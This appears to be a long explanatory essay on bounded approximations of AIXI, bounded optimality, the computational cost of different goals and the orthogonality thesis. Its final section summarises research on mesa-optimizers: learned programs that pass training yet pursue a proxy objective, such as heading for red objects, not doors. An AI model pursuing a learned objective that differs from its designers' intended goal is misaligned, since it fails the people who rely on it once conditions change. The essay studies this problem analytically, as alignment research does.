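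Each rival has strengths and weaknesses. U-Tree has fewer numbers to learn because it uses a small set of states, and both rivals can choose an action from stored values without simulating the future. But U-Tree can get permanently stuck with a poor grouping of states, and it has no theoretical guarantee of good performance.

### Pac-Man

Pac-Man was the largest problem, with about 10^60 possible game states. The agent did not know the layout of the 17 × 17 maze. Its 16-bit observation showed adjacent walls, any ghosts and food in its line of sight, whether food was within two, three or four cells, and whether a power pill was active. The agent lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught by a ghost. It gained 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

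The agent's score rose with experience and with the number of simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. But it could behave erratically in a long corridor with no food or ghosts in sight. This is to be expected of an agent that remembers about three cycles and plans four ahead, since nothing within that range favors one direction.

Veness and colleagues also count the agent's failure to chase ghosts after eating a power pill as a shortcoming. However, players of the arcade game earn points for catching ghosts, while the paper's list of rewards for the agent includes none. The agent could benefit only indirectly, for example if catching a ghost made the maze safer. It may have failed to learn a useful tactic, or it may have been pursuing the goal it was given rather than the goal of the original game.

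### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

A few hand-picked problems can't show how an agent performs in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced a broader test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which estimates Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the weighted average of an agent's reward over all computable environments.

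The test generates random programs and uses each one as an environment. The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions, plus a ninth that Legg and Veness added to produce random symbols. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. Short programs come up more often in random sampling, so the average needs no further weighting.

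Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore scores zero. They compared MC-AIXI-CTW with four other learners:

- **Freq** keeps the average reward for each action and ignores observations.
- **Q(0)** is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
- **Q(λ)** also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
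- **HLQ(λ)** does the same but adjusts its own learning rate.

With 100,000 cycles in each environment, MC-AIXI-CTW scored highest, followed by HLQ(λ), Q(λ), Q(0) and Freq. When Legg and Veness shortened the runs, all scores fell and MC-AIXI-CTW lost first place, but the other four agents stayed in the same order. Attempts to adapt MC-AIXI-CTW to shorter runs failed. Its larger model of the world appears to help only after a lot of experience.

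In runs of 50,000 cycles, more simulations consistently improved the agent's score. A longer memory helped only up to a depth of about 8 bits, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. With five possible symbols, an action, an observation and a reward take at least three bits each if they are coded separately, so 8 bits is less than one full cycle. Either most of these random environments need very little memory, or the agent needs more than 50,000 cycles to use a longer one. Legg and Veness suggest the second explanation.

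The choice of BF could affect the results, since another language would make different environments common. Changing the number of symbols or the order of the output made little difference to the ranking, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic language. A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), obtained similar scores for the four simpler agents but different scores for MC-AIXI-CTW, so the result for the AIXI approximation is the least secure of the five.

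### Reward and knowledge in the same maze

Aslanides and colleagues kept the ρUCT planner but replaced the context trees with models designed for mazes. In most of their experiments, the maze had 10 × 10 tiles and one hidden dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle. The penalty was 1 for moving over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. The best policy was to find the dispenser and stay there, for an average reward of 75 per cycle. Each agent planned six cycles ahead with 600 simulations, and the results were averages over 50 runs.

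The reward-seeking agent used two different models. The first specified the whole maze except the dispenser's location, which left 100 possibilities. With the second, the agent also had to learn the layout of the maze, the number of dispensers and how often they gave rewards. The agent earned significantly more reward with the second model, even though it had more to learn. Greater uncertainty gave it more reason to explore, so it was less likely to get stuck with a poor strategy. Even so, in a 20 × 20 maze, the agent settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

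The short horizon also had odd effects. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one possible world at random and acts for a while as if it were true. If it picked a world with the dispenser more than six steps away, no plan within the horizon earned a reward, and the agent did nothing useful. The ordinary agent did worse with a dispenser that always gave a reward than with one that gave a reward 75% of the time. The reliable dispenser let it rule out locations quickly, which often left only distant ones beyond its planning horizon.

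Aslanides and colleagues then ran the same design as a knowledge-seeking agent. One version, whose utility was how much each percept reduced its uncertainty, found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored over 90% of the maze by cycle 440. Changing the utility function was therefore enough, in the same kind of maze, to make the agent seek information instead of reward.

But the planner was not equally suited to every goal. ρUCT scales its estimates by the smallest and largest possible utilities. An agent that values improbable percepts by the negative logarithm of their probability has no largest possible utility, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. The designer therefore has to make up an upper limit, which Aslanides and colleagues expect to cause trouble in many environments. AIXI's formula does not require this limit because it has no scaling step.

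### The range of goals in these tests

MC-AIXI-CTW faced many reward rules in the nine problems from 2010 and the random programs of the AIQ test, with no change to the form of its predictor or planner. This is evidence that a bounded agent can pursue more than one kind of goal. However, the agent learned each rule from scratch, and none of these tests changed its goal after it had learned one.

The 2010 tests also relied on Veness and colleagues to set the agent's memory, horizon and schedule of random moves separately for each problem. Most rewards depended on the agent's latest move and the current state of a small game. None required the agent to remember something from hundreds of cycles earlier or to weigh many competing considerations.

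Poker took 2,000 times as much experience as the cheese maze, and Extended Tiger took 126 times as much search time per cycle as the corridor maze. But the problems differed in their worlds as well as their goals, so these figures don't show how much of the difference in resources was due to the goal. The AIQ test comes closer to a fair comparison because it reverses the rewards in an otherwise identical environment. Legg and Veness did this to make their estimates more precise and reported only the average of the two scores, so their results don't show whether agents learned both goals equally well.

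### Why larger problems are so difficult

In Pac-Man, the designers had already extracted much of the information the agent needed. For example, one bit indicated that a ghost was visible to the north. An agent that saw the screen would have to detect the ghost from thousands of pixels. A context tree has no concept of a ghost, so if the ghost moved one pixel to the left, the tree would treat the picture as a different context and could not reuse what it had learned. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

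The computation also grows quickly with the size of each percept. In the cheese maze, the agent imagines up to 4,000 percepts in half a second, and each requires 909 node updates, for a total of about 3.6 million. A gray-scale image of 84 × 84 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 56,448 bits. If the agent had a tree for each bit and enough memory for one previous image, a single percept would require about 4.8 billion updates. At the same speed, that would take 11 minutes, and 4,000 percepts would take a month.

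The time for each simulation grows only linearly with the horizon, but the agent may need many more simulations because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Aslanides and colleagues add that ρUCT wastes time on plans that go around in circles, because it compares histories and does not recognize when two of them lead to the same place.

Veness and colleagues proposed several improvements. Replacing the random moves in the planner's simulations with predictions of its own choices clearly improved results in the cheese maze. A prototype that spread the simulations over four to eight processor cores also looked promising. Three larger families of prediction models were available, but their prediction time grew exponentially with the length of the memory.

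The most direct way to address the problem of perception is to replace raw bits with more meaningful descriptions. A state abstraction treats different histories as the same if they agree on the features that matter, such as whether a ghost is near. Veness and colleagues had suggested trees that branch on logical statements about the history, and *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) combines logic with AIXI. Such an abstraction could let an agent reuse its experience in situations that differ only in irrelevant details, but the features, like the yes-or-no questions, have to suit the goal.

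### Approximations of AIXI in 2026

These agents are now mainly of historical interest as practical systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, that practical, scalable algorithms remain "elusive". They say that more computation allows ever closer approximations of AIXI, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. They describe more sophisticated versions, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, as an active area of research.

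Each extra bit of maximum program length doubles AIXItl's computation time per cycle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even if AIXItl benefited from all of this growth, its maximum program length could increase by only about 3.3 bits a year, or 33 bits in a decade, which is about four typed characters.

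Some recent theoretical work is aimed at reducing the amount of planning AIXI requires. Self-AIXI, one such variant, predicts its own future actions as well as its percepts, and uses these predictions to estimate the value of its next action instead of searching through every future plan for the best one. Genewein and colleagues cite this line of work as showing that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's computation. This would not remove the computational demands of universal prediction, but it would put most of the difficulty in a part that neural networks may be able to approximate.

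One way to approximate the mixture is to train a network on data from many different sources and penalize it for giving low probability to what happened. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in bits if the base is 2. Suppose the data come from the three earlier lamp programs, in proportion to the agent's belief in each, and the lamp turns green after left in three quarters of the examples. A network that always predicts green with probability 3/4 has an average penalty of 0.81 bits, and any other fixed prediction has a higher one. Training would therefore push the network towards the same prediction as the mixture, and the network would not need to run a list of programs.

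Genewein and colleagues argue that this method could in principle extend to the universal mixture, given a large enough network and good enough training. They consider training a large model to predict internet text to be already a bounded approximation of universal prediction, which improves with scale. This is much more practical than searching through programs, but it does not by itself produce an agent. To follow AIXI's design, a developer would have to add explicit planning and decision-making, and they consider it an open question how far current AI agents match that design.

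Other work addresses a flaw in the theory. Because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, it cannot consider an environment that contains it or another AIXI agent. An embedded version, published in 2025, widens the class of environments so that an agent can reason about other universal agents. This makes the theory more realistic, since any actual machine is part of its world, but Genewein and colleagues present it as an extension of the theory, not a faster algorithm.

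They think these results give some reason to believe that current methods could lead to superintelligence without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier. But they say the arguments are incomplete and inconclusive, and that universal AI theory is arguably not the main influence on modern AI development. They also note that current models are still clearly weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

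## A best bounded program exists for every goal, but goals differ in cost

AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW each suit some goals better than others, but every goal has a best bounded agent, and the argument for this doesn't depend on either design. A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so for every utility function at least one of them scores highest. That program may still be bad at achieving the goal, and a good agent for one goal may need far more computation than a good agent for another.

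### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this argument an exact form in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), five years before Hutter proposed AIXI. They thought AI research had adopted an unsuitable ideal, the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Working out that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Many researchers aimed instead for programs that eventually find the right choice. A chess program of this kind may take 10^50 times too long to pick the right move, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

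Russell and Subramanian's solution was to compare whole programs instead of single actions. A machine *M* runs a program *p* for one time step after another while the environment carries on changing. If the program has not reached a decision, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. A utility function *U* then scores the resulting history of the environment, *h(p, E)*. If the designer is unsure which environment *E* the agent will face and gives each one a probability *w(E)*, the value of the program and the best program are

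$$V(p) = \sum_E w(E)\,U\bigl(h(p,E)\bigr), \qquad p^* = \arg\max_{p \in L_M} V(p)$$

where $L_M$ is the set of all programs that *M* can run. The program *p\** is bounded-optimal. It must exist, because a finite list of numbers always has a largest member. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, or about 67 million. It can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result in a tournament. Russell and Subramanian add that they are "not yet ready to announce" which one.

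The argument places few restrictions on *U*. Because *U* scores the states of the environment and not only the agent's percepts, it can give different scores to a room full of diamonds and a perfect film of one, which AIXI's goal cannot do. The memory limit also removes the exception that Wyeth and Hutter found, in which an agent gets 1 − 1/*t* for acting in cycle *t*, so waiting another cycle is always better. Suppose the machine has 10 bits of memory in all and its percepts never change. It has at most 1,024 states, so if it doesn't act in its first 1,024 cycles, it must return to an earlier state and repeat the same steps forever without acting. No program can therefore score more than 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999, and at least one program achieves the highest score.

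*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) combines bounded optimality with AIXI's universal mixture. The candidates are all policies that use at most a fixed number of steps per cycle and a fixed number of bits for code and memory. A policy may rewrite its own code if the new code stays within these limits. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under the mixture. No program can calculate which policy that is, because the mixture is uncomputable, but the policy itself is an ordinary program that a real machine could run.

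In a second version, the environment also runs the agent and can change or destroy it. The designer chooses only the agent's initial bits. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. Another utility function counts the cells that are on in the whole grid. The definition works with either function without any other change, and each function has a best initial square of a given size.

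### Why the best program may be neither capable nor general

Suppose the goal is to print a particular random string of 1,000 bits, and the machine can run programs of at most 100 bits. There are fewer than 2^101 such programs but 2^1000 strings, so for nearly every string no program succeeds. Every program then scores 0, and one that does nothing is as good as any other. The finite-maximum argument still holds for this goal, but it doesn't support the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have it.

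The best program may also be a narrow routine. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and sends each letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. It can choose among rules that differ in speed and quality, such as neural networks of different sizes. In one case, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 4 seconds, the best program runs only the first rule. With 6 seconds it runs the second, and with 8 seconds the third. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline as part of the utility function, so these are three goals with three different best programs, each of which can only sort letters.

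These programs also contain no description of their goals. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent may or may not represent it. Orseau and Ring make the same point about their best policy. The argument therefore supports design-time orthogonality, but a bounded-optimal program need not have a goal that can be replaced.

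A designer can demand more generality by averaging the score over many environments, as Orseau and Ring do. An agent that makes paperclips in thousands of unfamiliar worlds has to learn and plan. But if the goal is to always press the left button, a single instruction is optimal in every world. A more intelligent agent could also have this goal, but its intelligence would not help. For demanding goals, the important question is how high the best score is, which the finite-maximum argument does not answer.

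### Armstrong's designer

Armstrong tries to answer this question with a thought experiment in *General purpose intelligence*. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal *G*, that must design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish *G*. The agent would find the most effective design possible, and Armstrong concludes that the result is "the high-intelligence real-world agent we are looking for". Nobody has such a designer, but Armstrong thinks this doesn't matter, because any AI that it could successfully design can exist.

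The first premise is that the designer can have any goal. A commenter on the online draft pointed out that AIXI can maximize only functions of its sense data. The programs in its mixture may describe the world in any terms, so nobody can simply give AIXI a goal about the state of the world. Armstrong accepted the correction, but it does little to weaken the thought experiment, because the designer need not be AIXI. Someone with unlimited time and a complete description of the world could run every program that fits on the machine and score the results. With that designer, however, the thought experiment proves only what the finite-maximum argument already proves.

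The most effective agent for *G* need not be highly intelligent, contrary to the second premise. Even if the designer has unlimited intelligence, its best 100-bit program for printing a random 1,000-bit string would almost certainly fail, because the program is too short to contain the information needed.

Armstrong argues that a critic of his conclusion must believe that, for some goal *G*, no efficient real-world algorithm can exist. The critic must then also believe that the unlimited designer would fail, as would a human society that spent a million years and huge resources on building an AI with that goal. A society that pursued *G* directly would have to fail too, and neither reinforcement learning nor evolution could ever produce an efficient agent for it. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but notes that they all follow from the first.

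The claims on the list are implausible for a goal like making paperclips, since a human society can make paperclips. But if "efficient" means good at achieving *G*, the claims are true of some goals that are easy to describe but impossible to achieve. The list also omits a moderate critic, who accepts that every achievable goal has a capable agent but thinks that some of these agents need a thousand times as much computation as others for equally hard goals. That critic rejects strong orthogonality without believing anything on the list.

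### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky challenges critics to explain why the formulas for unbounded agents should shrink to a practical size for some goals but not for others. He reports that by early 2017 the most recent agents could also reason reliably about their own successors, in time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. (For a size of 10, $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits.) These agents still accepted any utility function, and each more efficient algorithm that does the same forces critics to narrow their claim further.

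Yudkowsky's challenge works best against the idea that every AI will adopt one particular morality. Armstrong calls that idea convergence and distinguishes it from incompleteness, the weaker claim that there are some goals that no superintelligence people could build would be able to have. He concedes that his own arguments are less effective against incompleteness, and Yudkowsky's challenge is too.

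A reduction might also favor some goals for known computational reasons. For example, MC-AIXI-CTW saves time by looking only at recent bits, which makes rewards for remembering old events harder or impossible to learn.

Yudkowsky has a good reply to examples like this. His thesis requires at least one suitable design for each goal, and he accepts that a given design may suit only some goals. A critic therefore has to show that every efficient design has trouble with the same goal, which is much harder than finding a flaw in one design. But a shortage of proven counterexamples doesn't prove that all goals require equal computing resources.

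Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He admits that the argument is very generic. It would equally support the claim that some such mind prints a given random string of two million bits, but for nearly every string of that length, none of those minds does.

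### A fair comparison of costs

Yudkowsky compares an agent paid to pursue a goal with one that wants the same thing for its own sake. This comparison can separate the difficulty of the goal from any extra computing power needed to pursue it for its own sake. A fair comparison gives both agents the same kind of machine, the same senses and the same information about the world. If the second agent still needs a larger or faster machine to do as well, the difference counts against strong orthogonality.

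Russell and Subramanian similarly measure a program's shortcomings by how many times faster its machine would have to be for it to match the best program. They construct a single program that runs the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on time units, one after another. In their simple model, a machine four times as fast is enough for this program to match the best procedure for any deadline, even an unknown one, so serving many goals takes little extra speed. But these goals all rank the possible actions in the same order and differ only in how time affects the actions' value, so the result does not extend to goals as different as making paperclips and making diamonds.

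### Describing the goal

Even goals far smaller than Armstrong's example, which takes five planets' worth of material to describe, can overwhelm an ordinary computer. Suppose a building has 40 doors, each of which is open or closed, and the goal specifies for each of the 2^40 combinations whether a lamp should be on. If the choices follow no pattern, listing them takes about 10^12 bits, or 137 gigabytes. Some lists can be replaced by a one-line rule, such as "on if more than half the doors are open", but fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Most goals of this form are therefore too large for a machine with less than 137 gigabytes of storage.

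Converting a goal into a utility function can hide the resources the goal requires. Armstrong notes that a system of moral duties is equivalent to a utility function that gives 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. But that function has to specify the correct decision in every case. If the duties have no short summary, the description of the goal may be as long as a table of the agent's entire behavior.

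An agent that is paid to set the lamp needs the same list. It could keep the list on an external disk, but so could an agent that cares about the lamp for its own sake. The storage needed to describe the goal therefore depends on the goal itself, whatever the agent's reason for pursuing it, and strong orthogonality allows for this. "Any goal" is still too broad, because the great majority of possible utility functions for a complex world are too long for any bounded agent to store.

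### Evaluating the goal

A goal can be short to state but difficult to achieve or even to check. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe equal 0 as often as possible. The hash function, SHA-512, turns any input into 512 bits that look random. Nobody can measure the quantum state of the universe, so no agent could tell whether it had succeeded. Nobody knows a practical way to find even an ordinary file with a hash of 0.

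The second difficulty is easy to see in the smaller goal of finding a file whose hash begins with a given number of zero bits. A computer that checks 10 million files a second needs about a tenth of a second for 20 zeros, 31 hours for 40 and 3,700 years for 60. For all 512 bits it would need about 10^154 attempts. Checking one file takes the same time in every case, so how easy a goal is to evaluate is a poor guide to how easy it is to achieve.

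Slow evaluation is a problem even if the goal is achievable, because a planner has to score many imagined futures. In the cheese maze, MC-AIXI-CTW ran 500 simulations in half a second. If calculating utility took one second per simulation, choosing a single action would take more than eight minutes. A designer would use a quick estimate for most futures and save the full calculation for the most promising ones.

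A paid agent would have just as much trouble with the hash, and it would need the same quick estimates if the work was slow to evaluate. These difficulties don't count against strong orthogonality. Neither does another of Yudkowsky's examples, the goal of having a number of apples on the table that is both even and odd, because nobody could achieve it, however much they were paid.

### Learning the goal from feedback

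Some agents receive no description of their goal and have to learn it from rewards. Suppose an agent has to open a combination lock whose dials each have ten digits. With sparse rewards, it gets 1 for opening the lock and nothing otherwise. With shaped rewards, it gets an equal share of 1 for each correct digit, which is 1/6 if the lock has six dials. Both reward rules give the highest reward for the same combination.

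| Dials | Average attempts with a sparse reward | Most attempts needed with a shaped reward | Time at one attempt per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 28 | 8 minutes against 28 seconds |
| 6 | 500,000 | 55 | 6 days against 55 seconds |
| 12 | 500 billion | 109 | 16,000 years against 109 seconds |

With the shaped reward, the agent can solve one dial at a time, because the reward rises when it finds a correct digit. With the sparse reward, a combination with 11 correct digits earns no more than one with none, so the agent can only guess.

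Shaping may also change the goal. Suppose the agent has found five of the six digits, and the last dial is so stiff that turning it subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. An agent that gets 1 for opening the lock would turn the dial, but an agent that gets 1/6 for each digit would gain only about 0.17, so it would leave the lock closed. The designer could prevent this by taking back all partial rewards whenever an attempt ends with the lock closed. But to give partial rewards, the designer has to know the correct digits, and then it would be simpler to tell the agent the combination.

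Whether this difficulty counts against strong orthogonality depends on how else the agent can learn about the combination. If the rewards are the only source of information, a paid locksmith faces the same 500,000 attempts, so the difficulty comes from the task. The case is different if the agent could learn about the combination in another way. Suppose the six dials control six stages of a machine that bends wire, and only one combination produces a paperclip. If each setting always has the same effect on the wire, an agent can observe all 60 settings and work out the right combination without trying it. The same 60 observations would help an agent that wanted to make fish hooks.

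A person who accepts an offer of money for paperclips already has a lot of knowledge of this kind. An agent that starts from nothing and gets a reward only for finished paperclips needs about 500,000 attempts, more than 8,000 times the 60 observations. These extra attempts count against strong orthogonality for agents that learn everything from the reward for one goal, because the same agent would learn an equally achievable goal much more easily if its rewards arrived gradually. They don't count against strong orthogonality for agents that learn how the world works first, provided the designer can then give them the goal in a form they can use for planning.

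### Planning for the goal

Even an agent that knows its goal and its world exactly may be unable to work out what to do. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987, *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*) studied worlds with finitely many states, where each action leads to new states with known probabilities and earns known rewards. If the agent always sees the current state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time, so an efficient method is very unlikely to exist.

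*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* is more directly relevant to agents with limited memory, because it considers policies with short descriptions in partially observed worlds that last for a limited number of steps. Even calculating the expected reward of one such policy is hard, because chance can produce an enormous number of different histories. Finding the best small policy is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete, which roughly means guessing a policy and then checking it with a calculation of that kind. This is probably somewhat easier than finding the best policy of any size, but still far from practical in the worst case.

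If the process has no last step, no algorithm can decide for every partially observed problem whether a good enough policy exists. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that Madani and colleagues proved this in 1999 for each of the main ways of adding up rewards.

| What the agent sees | Number of steps | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Limited or unlimited | Polynomial time |
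| Nothing | Limited | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | Limited | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state, with a small policy | Limited | $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete |
| Part of the state or nothing | Unlimited | No algorithm works for every problem |

The last result is consistent with the finite-maximum argument because the undecidable problem arises when a policy's memory has no limit. Suppose instead that the agent has 10 bits of memory and acts in a known world with 100 states. There are then at most 102,400 combinations of world state and memory. If later rewards count for less, a computer can calculate the value of any program the agent can run by solving a set of linear equations, so it could compare all the programs one by one.

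Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that in partially observed worlds, an agent most likely cannot follow the best policy with a polynomial amount of time and memory per decision, even if it had unlimited time to prepare beforehand. Armstrong's all-powerful designer could therefore spend that preparation time and still be unable to build a small, fast agent that acts optimally. It would have to settle for the best agent that fits those limits, which for some problems may be much worse than the ideal.

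An agent's goal can determine how hard its planning problem is, even if its environment and senses stay the same. Imagine a room with 40 hidden switches that influence one another, and a visible lamp with its own button. An agent that wants to keep the lamp on can ignore the switches, so its planning problem is easy. An agent that wants all the switches up at the same time may have to track the probabilities of about 10^12 combinations, which could make its planning problem very hard.

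The form of the goal can also affect how hard it is to plan for. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability* considers goals such as keeping a property true forever or reaching a desired state again and again, rather than maximizing expected reward. If such a goal has to be met with certainty, the agent only needs to know which states are possible, not how likely each one is. With 10 states, there are 1,023 sets of possible states but infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to the states. If the agent instead has to reach a target at the lowest expected total cost, an algorithm can approximate that cost when every step has a positive cost, but no algorithm can do so for every problem when some steps have negative costs.

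These results describe the hardest cases in large families of problems, so they don't show that any particular goal is hard. They also apply regardless of why the agent has its goal. Someone who is paid to put all 40 switches up has the same planning problem as an agent that wants them up for its own sake. Strong orthogonality therefore allows for the computation that planning requires, even when planning requires more than anything else.

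### Goals about details that the agent's model leaves out

A bounded agent also needs a model of its world that is small enough to use. AIXI reweights the programs in its mixture by how well they predict percepts, and MC-AIXI-CTW does the same with its context trees. This is a sensible test if the goal is a function of percepts. If the goal concerns a hidden state, two models can predict every percept equally well and still assign different utilities to the same action.

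Suppose an agent drops stones into a sealed box and sees only the box's weight. In each cycle it can add a diamond or a piece of glass that weighs the same. A diamond in the box adds 1 to utility and glass adds nothing, but fetching a diamond subtracts 0.01. The agent has two models. The detailed model keeps separate counts of diamonds and glass. The simple model is 10 bits shorter and counts only the total number of stones, all of which the utility function treats as diamonds because the model doesn't distinguish diamonds from glass.

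Both models predict the weight perfectly, so no reading will change their relative probabilities. The simple model's prior probability is 1,024 times that of the detailed one, or about 99.9% of the total. Fetching a diamond is worth 0.99 under both models. Glass is worth 1 under the simple model and 0 under the detailed one, for a weighted average of about 0.999. The agent therefore fills the box with glass, even though adding diamonds would be just as easy and its utility function gives glass no value.

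With a difference of only 5 bits, the detailed model would get about 3% of the agent's belief, and the agent would choose diamonds. But if the detailed model exceeded the agent's limits on length or time, it would get none. A real machine is part of the world it models, so its models must leave something out. If the goal were to maximize the weight of the box, leaving out the kind of stone would do no harm.

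This difficulty isn't a counterexample to strong orthogonality, because it comes from the information an agent receives rather than from its goal. If an employer opened the box after every cycle and paid an agent for each diamond, the simple model would predict the payments wrongly and soon lose its weight. An agent that wanted diamonds for their own sake would not get this extra information. If the employer paid only after the agent had finished its work, a paid agent with the same two models would also choose glass. And if the designer gave both agents an instrument that could identify diamonds, both could learn the difference.

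The example does count against a stronger version of the claim, in which a designer can build one bounded predictor without knowing the goal and then attach any utility function to it. Such a predictor may have discarded details that the goal depends on. A designer who knows that the goal is diamonds can choose the detailed model from the beginning, and the 10 extra bits may matter little. A capable agent for diamonds is therefore possible, but the choice of model has to depend on the goal. The problem would become a true counterexample if a hired agent could achieve some hidden goal but designers had no way to test whether a model represented that goal correctly. Christiano raised a similar possibility, that training may adequately supervise only goals about sense data.

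## Whether the goal carries over to programs the agent finds or writes

Levin search, Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXItl all select other programs. The designer's goal determines which program they select, but the selected program need not have that goal itself. It may do well during the search for some other reason and fail later. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same problem with each new version.

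The severity of the problem depends on how the method filters programs. Levin search checks each program's answer and AIXItl requires a proof about expected reward, while most machine learning relies on observed scores.

### Two programs with the same score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red. Suppose a designer tests programs in 100 such mazes, where nothing else is red, and then uses the program that does best in 100 mazes that each have a blue door and a red chair.

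| | Program that goes to doors | Program that goes to red objects |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 test mazes | 100 | 100 |
| Successes in 100 later mazes | 100 | 0 |

These two programs get the same test scores, so the search has to use something other than the goal to choose between them. If it favors short programs, and code that recognizes red is shorter than code that recognizes doors, it will keep the wrong one.

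Checking every answer avoids this. If Levin search has to find a path through one of the later mazes, the check rejects the path to the chair, and the search continues until some program outputs a path to the door. Levin search keeps only the answer, so the aims of the program that produced it hardly matter. But the answer has to be checked before anyone uses it, which is possible if the path can be checked on a map, but not if a robot can only test it by walking.

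A proof can rule out failures that no test has revealed. Hutter's fastest algorithm would never run the program that goes to red objects, because the program's output differs from the specification when the door is blue. AIXItl could accept that program, because AIXItl's proofs only show that a program's rating of itself is never too high. That is enough protection if the designer gives AIXItl a utility function that counts doors. In a maze with a blue door, the program can't have a high valid rating, so AIXItl will follow any program that has one.

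Standard AIXItl is less safe because it learns about rewards from experience. After the agent has been rewarded for reaching 100 red doors, the universal mixture still contains environments that reward doors and environments that reward red objects. If the environments that reward red objects have most of the weight, a program that heads for the red chair can have a high, valid rating. The proof shows that the program suits the agent's belief about the goal, which may differ from the goal the designer intended.

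### Programs with objectives of their own

The program that goes to red objects might follow a simple rule, or it might plan how to reach them. Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on programs that plan. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

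Training a neural network is also a search, and the network it finds may itself be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Its own objective is the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training is the base objective. If the mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy for its own objective, the two are related by

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\bigr]$$

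where *θ* stands for the network's parameters and *π* for a policy. Training chooses parameters by the policy they produce, so a network gets no credit for having the right objective.

For example, suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that nothing else turns it on. Training rewards the agent when the lamp is on. A network whose goal is to press the button will behave identically to one whose goal is to have the lamp on. The training data show which goal matches the reward, because the reward comes when the lamp turns on, not when the button is pressed. But selecting networks by their behavior does not use this information.

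Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might find an optimizer at all. They measure the work of a search in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Finding a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f(x)* bits. The total for each situation is then

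$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and producing a network that can do 50 bits of search uses 500 of them. With 5 kinds of situation, training that uses all of *P* on ready-made rules can supply 200 bits for each kind, while the searching network gets 100 bits of rules plus 50 bits of search, or 150 in total. With 100 kinds, ready-made rules supply only 10 bits each, and the searching network gets 5 + 50 = 55. A varied world therefore favors networks that do their own searching. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, which exaggerates this advantage.

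Such a network may have the wrong objective because many objectives fit the training data. Some of the wrong ones will probably also be shorter to describe than the right one, and easier to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them desires for things like food and company. A child who dislikes pain already has a reason to avoid stubbing a toe, whereas a child who cared only about passing on its genes would first have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

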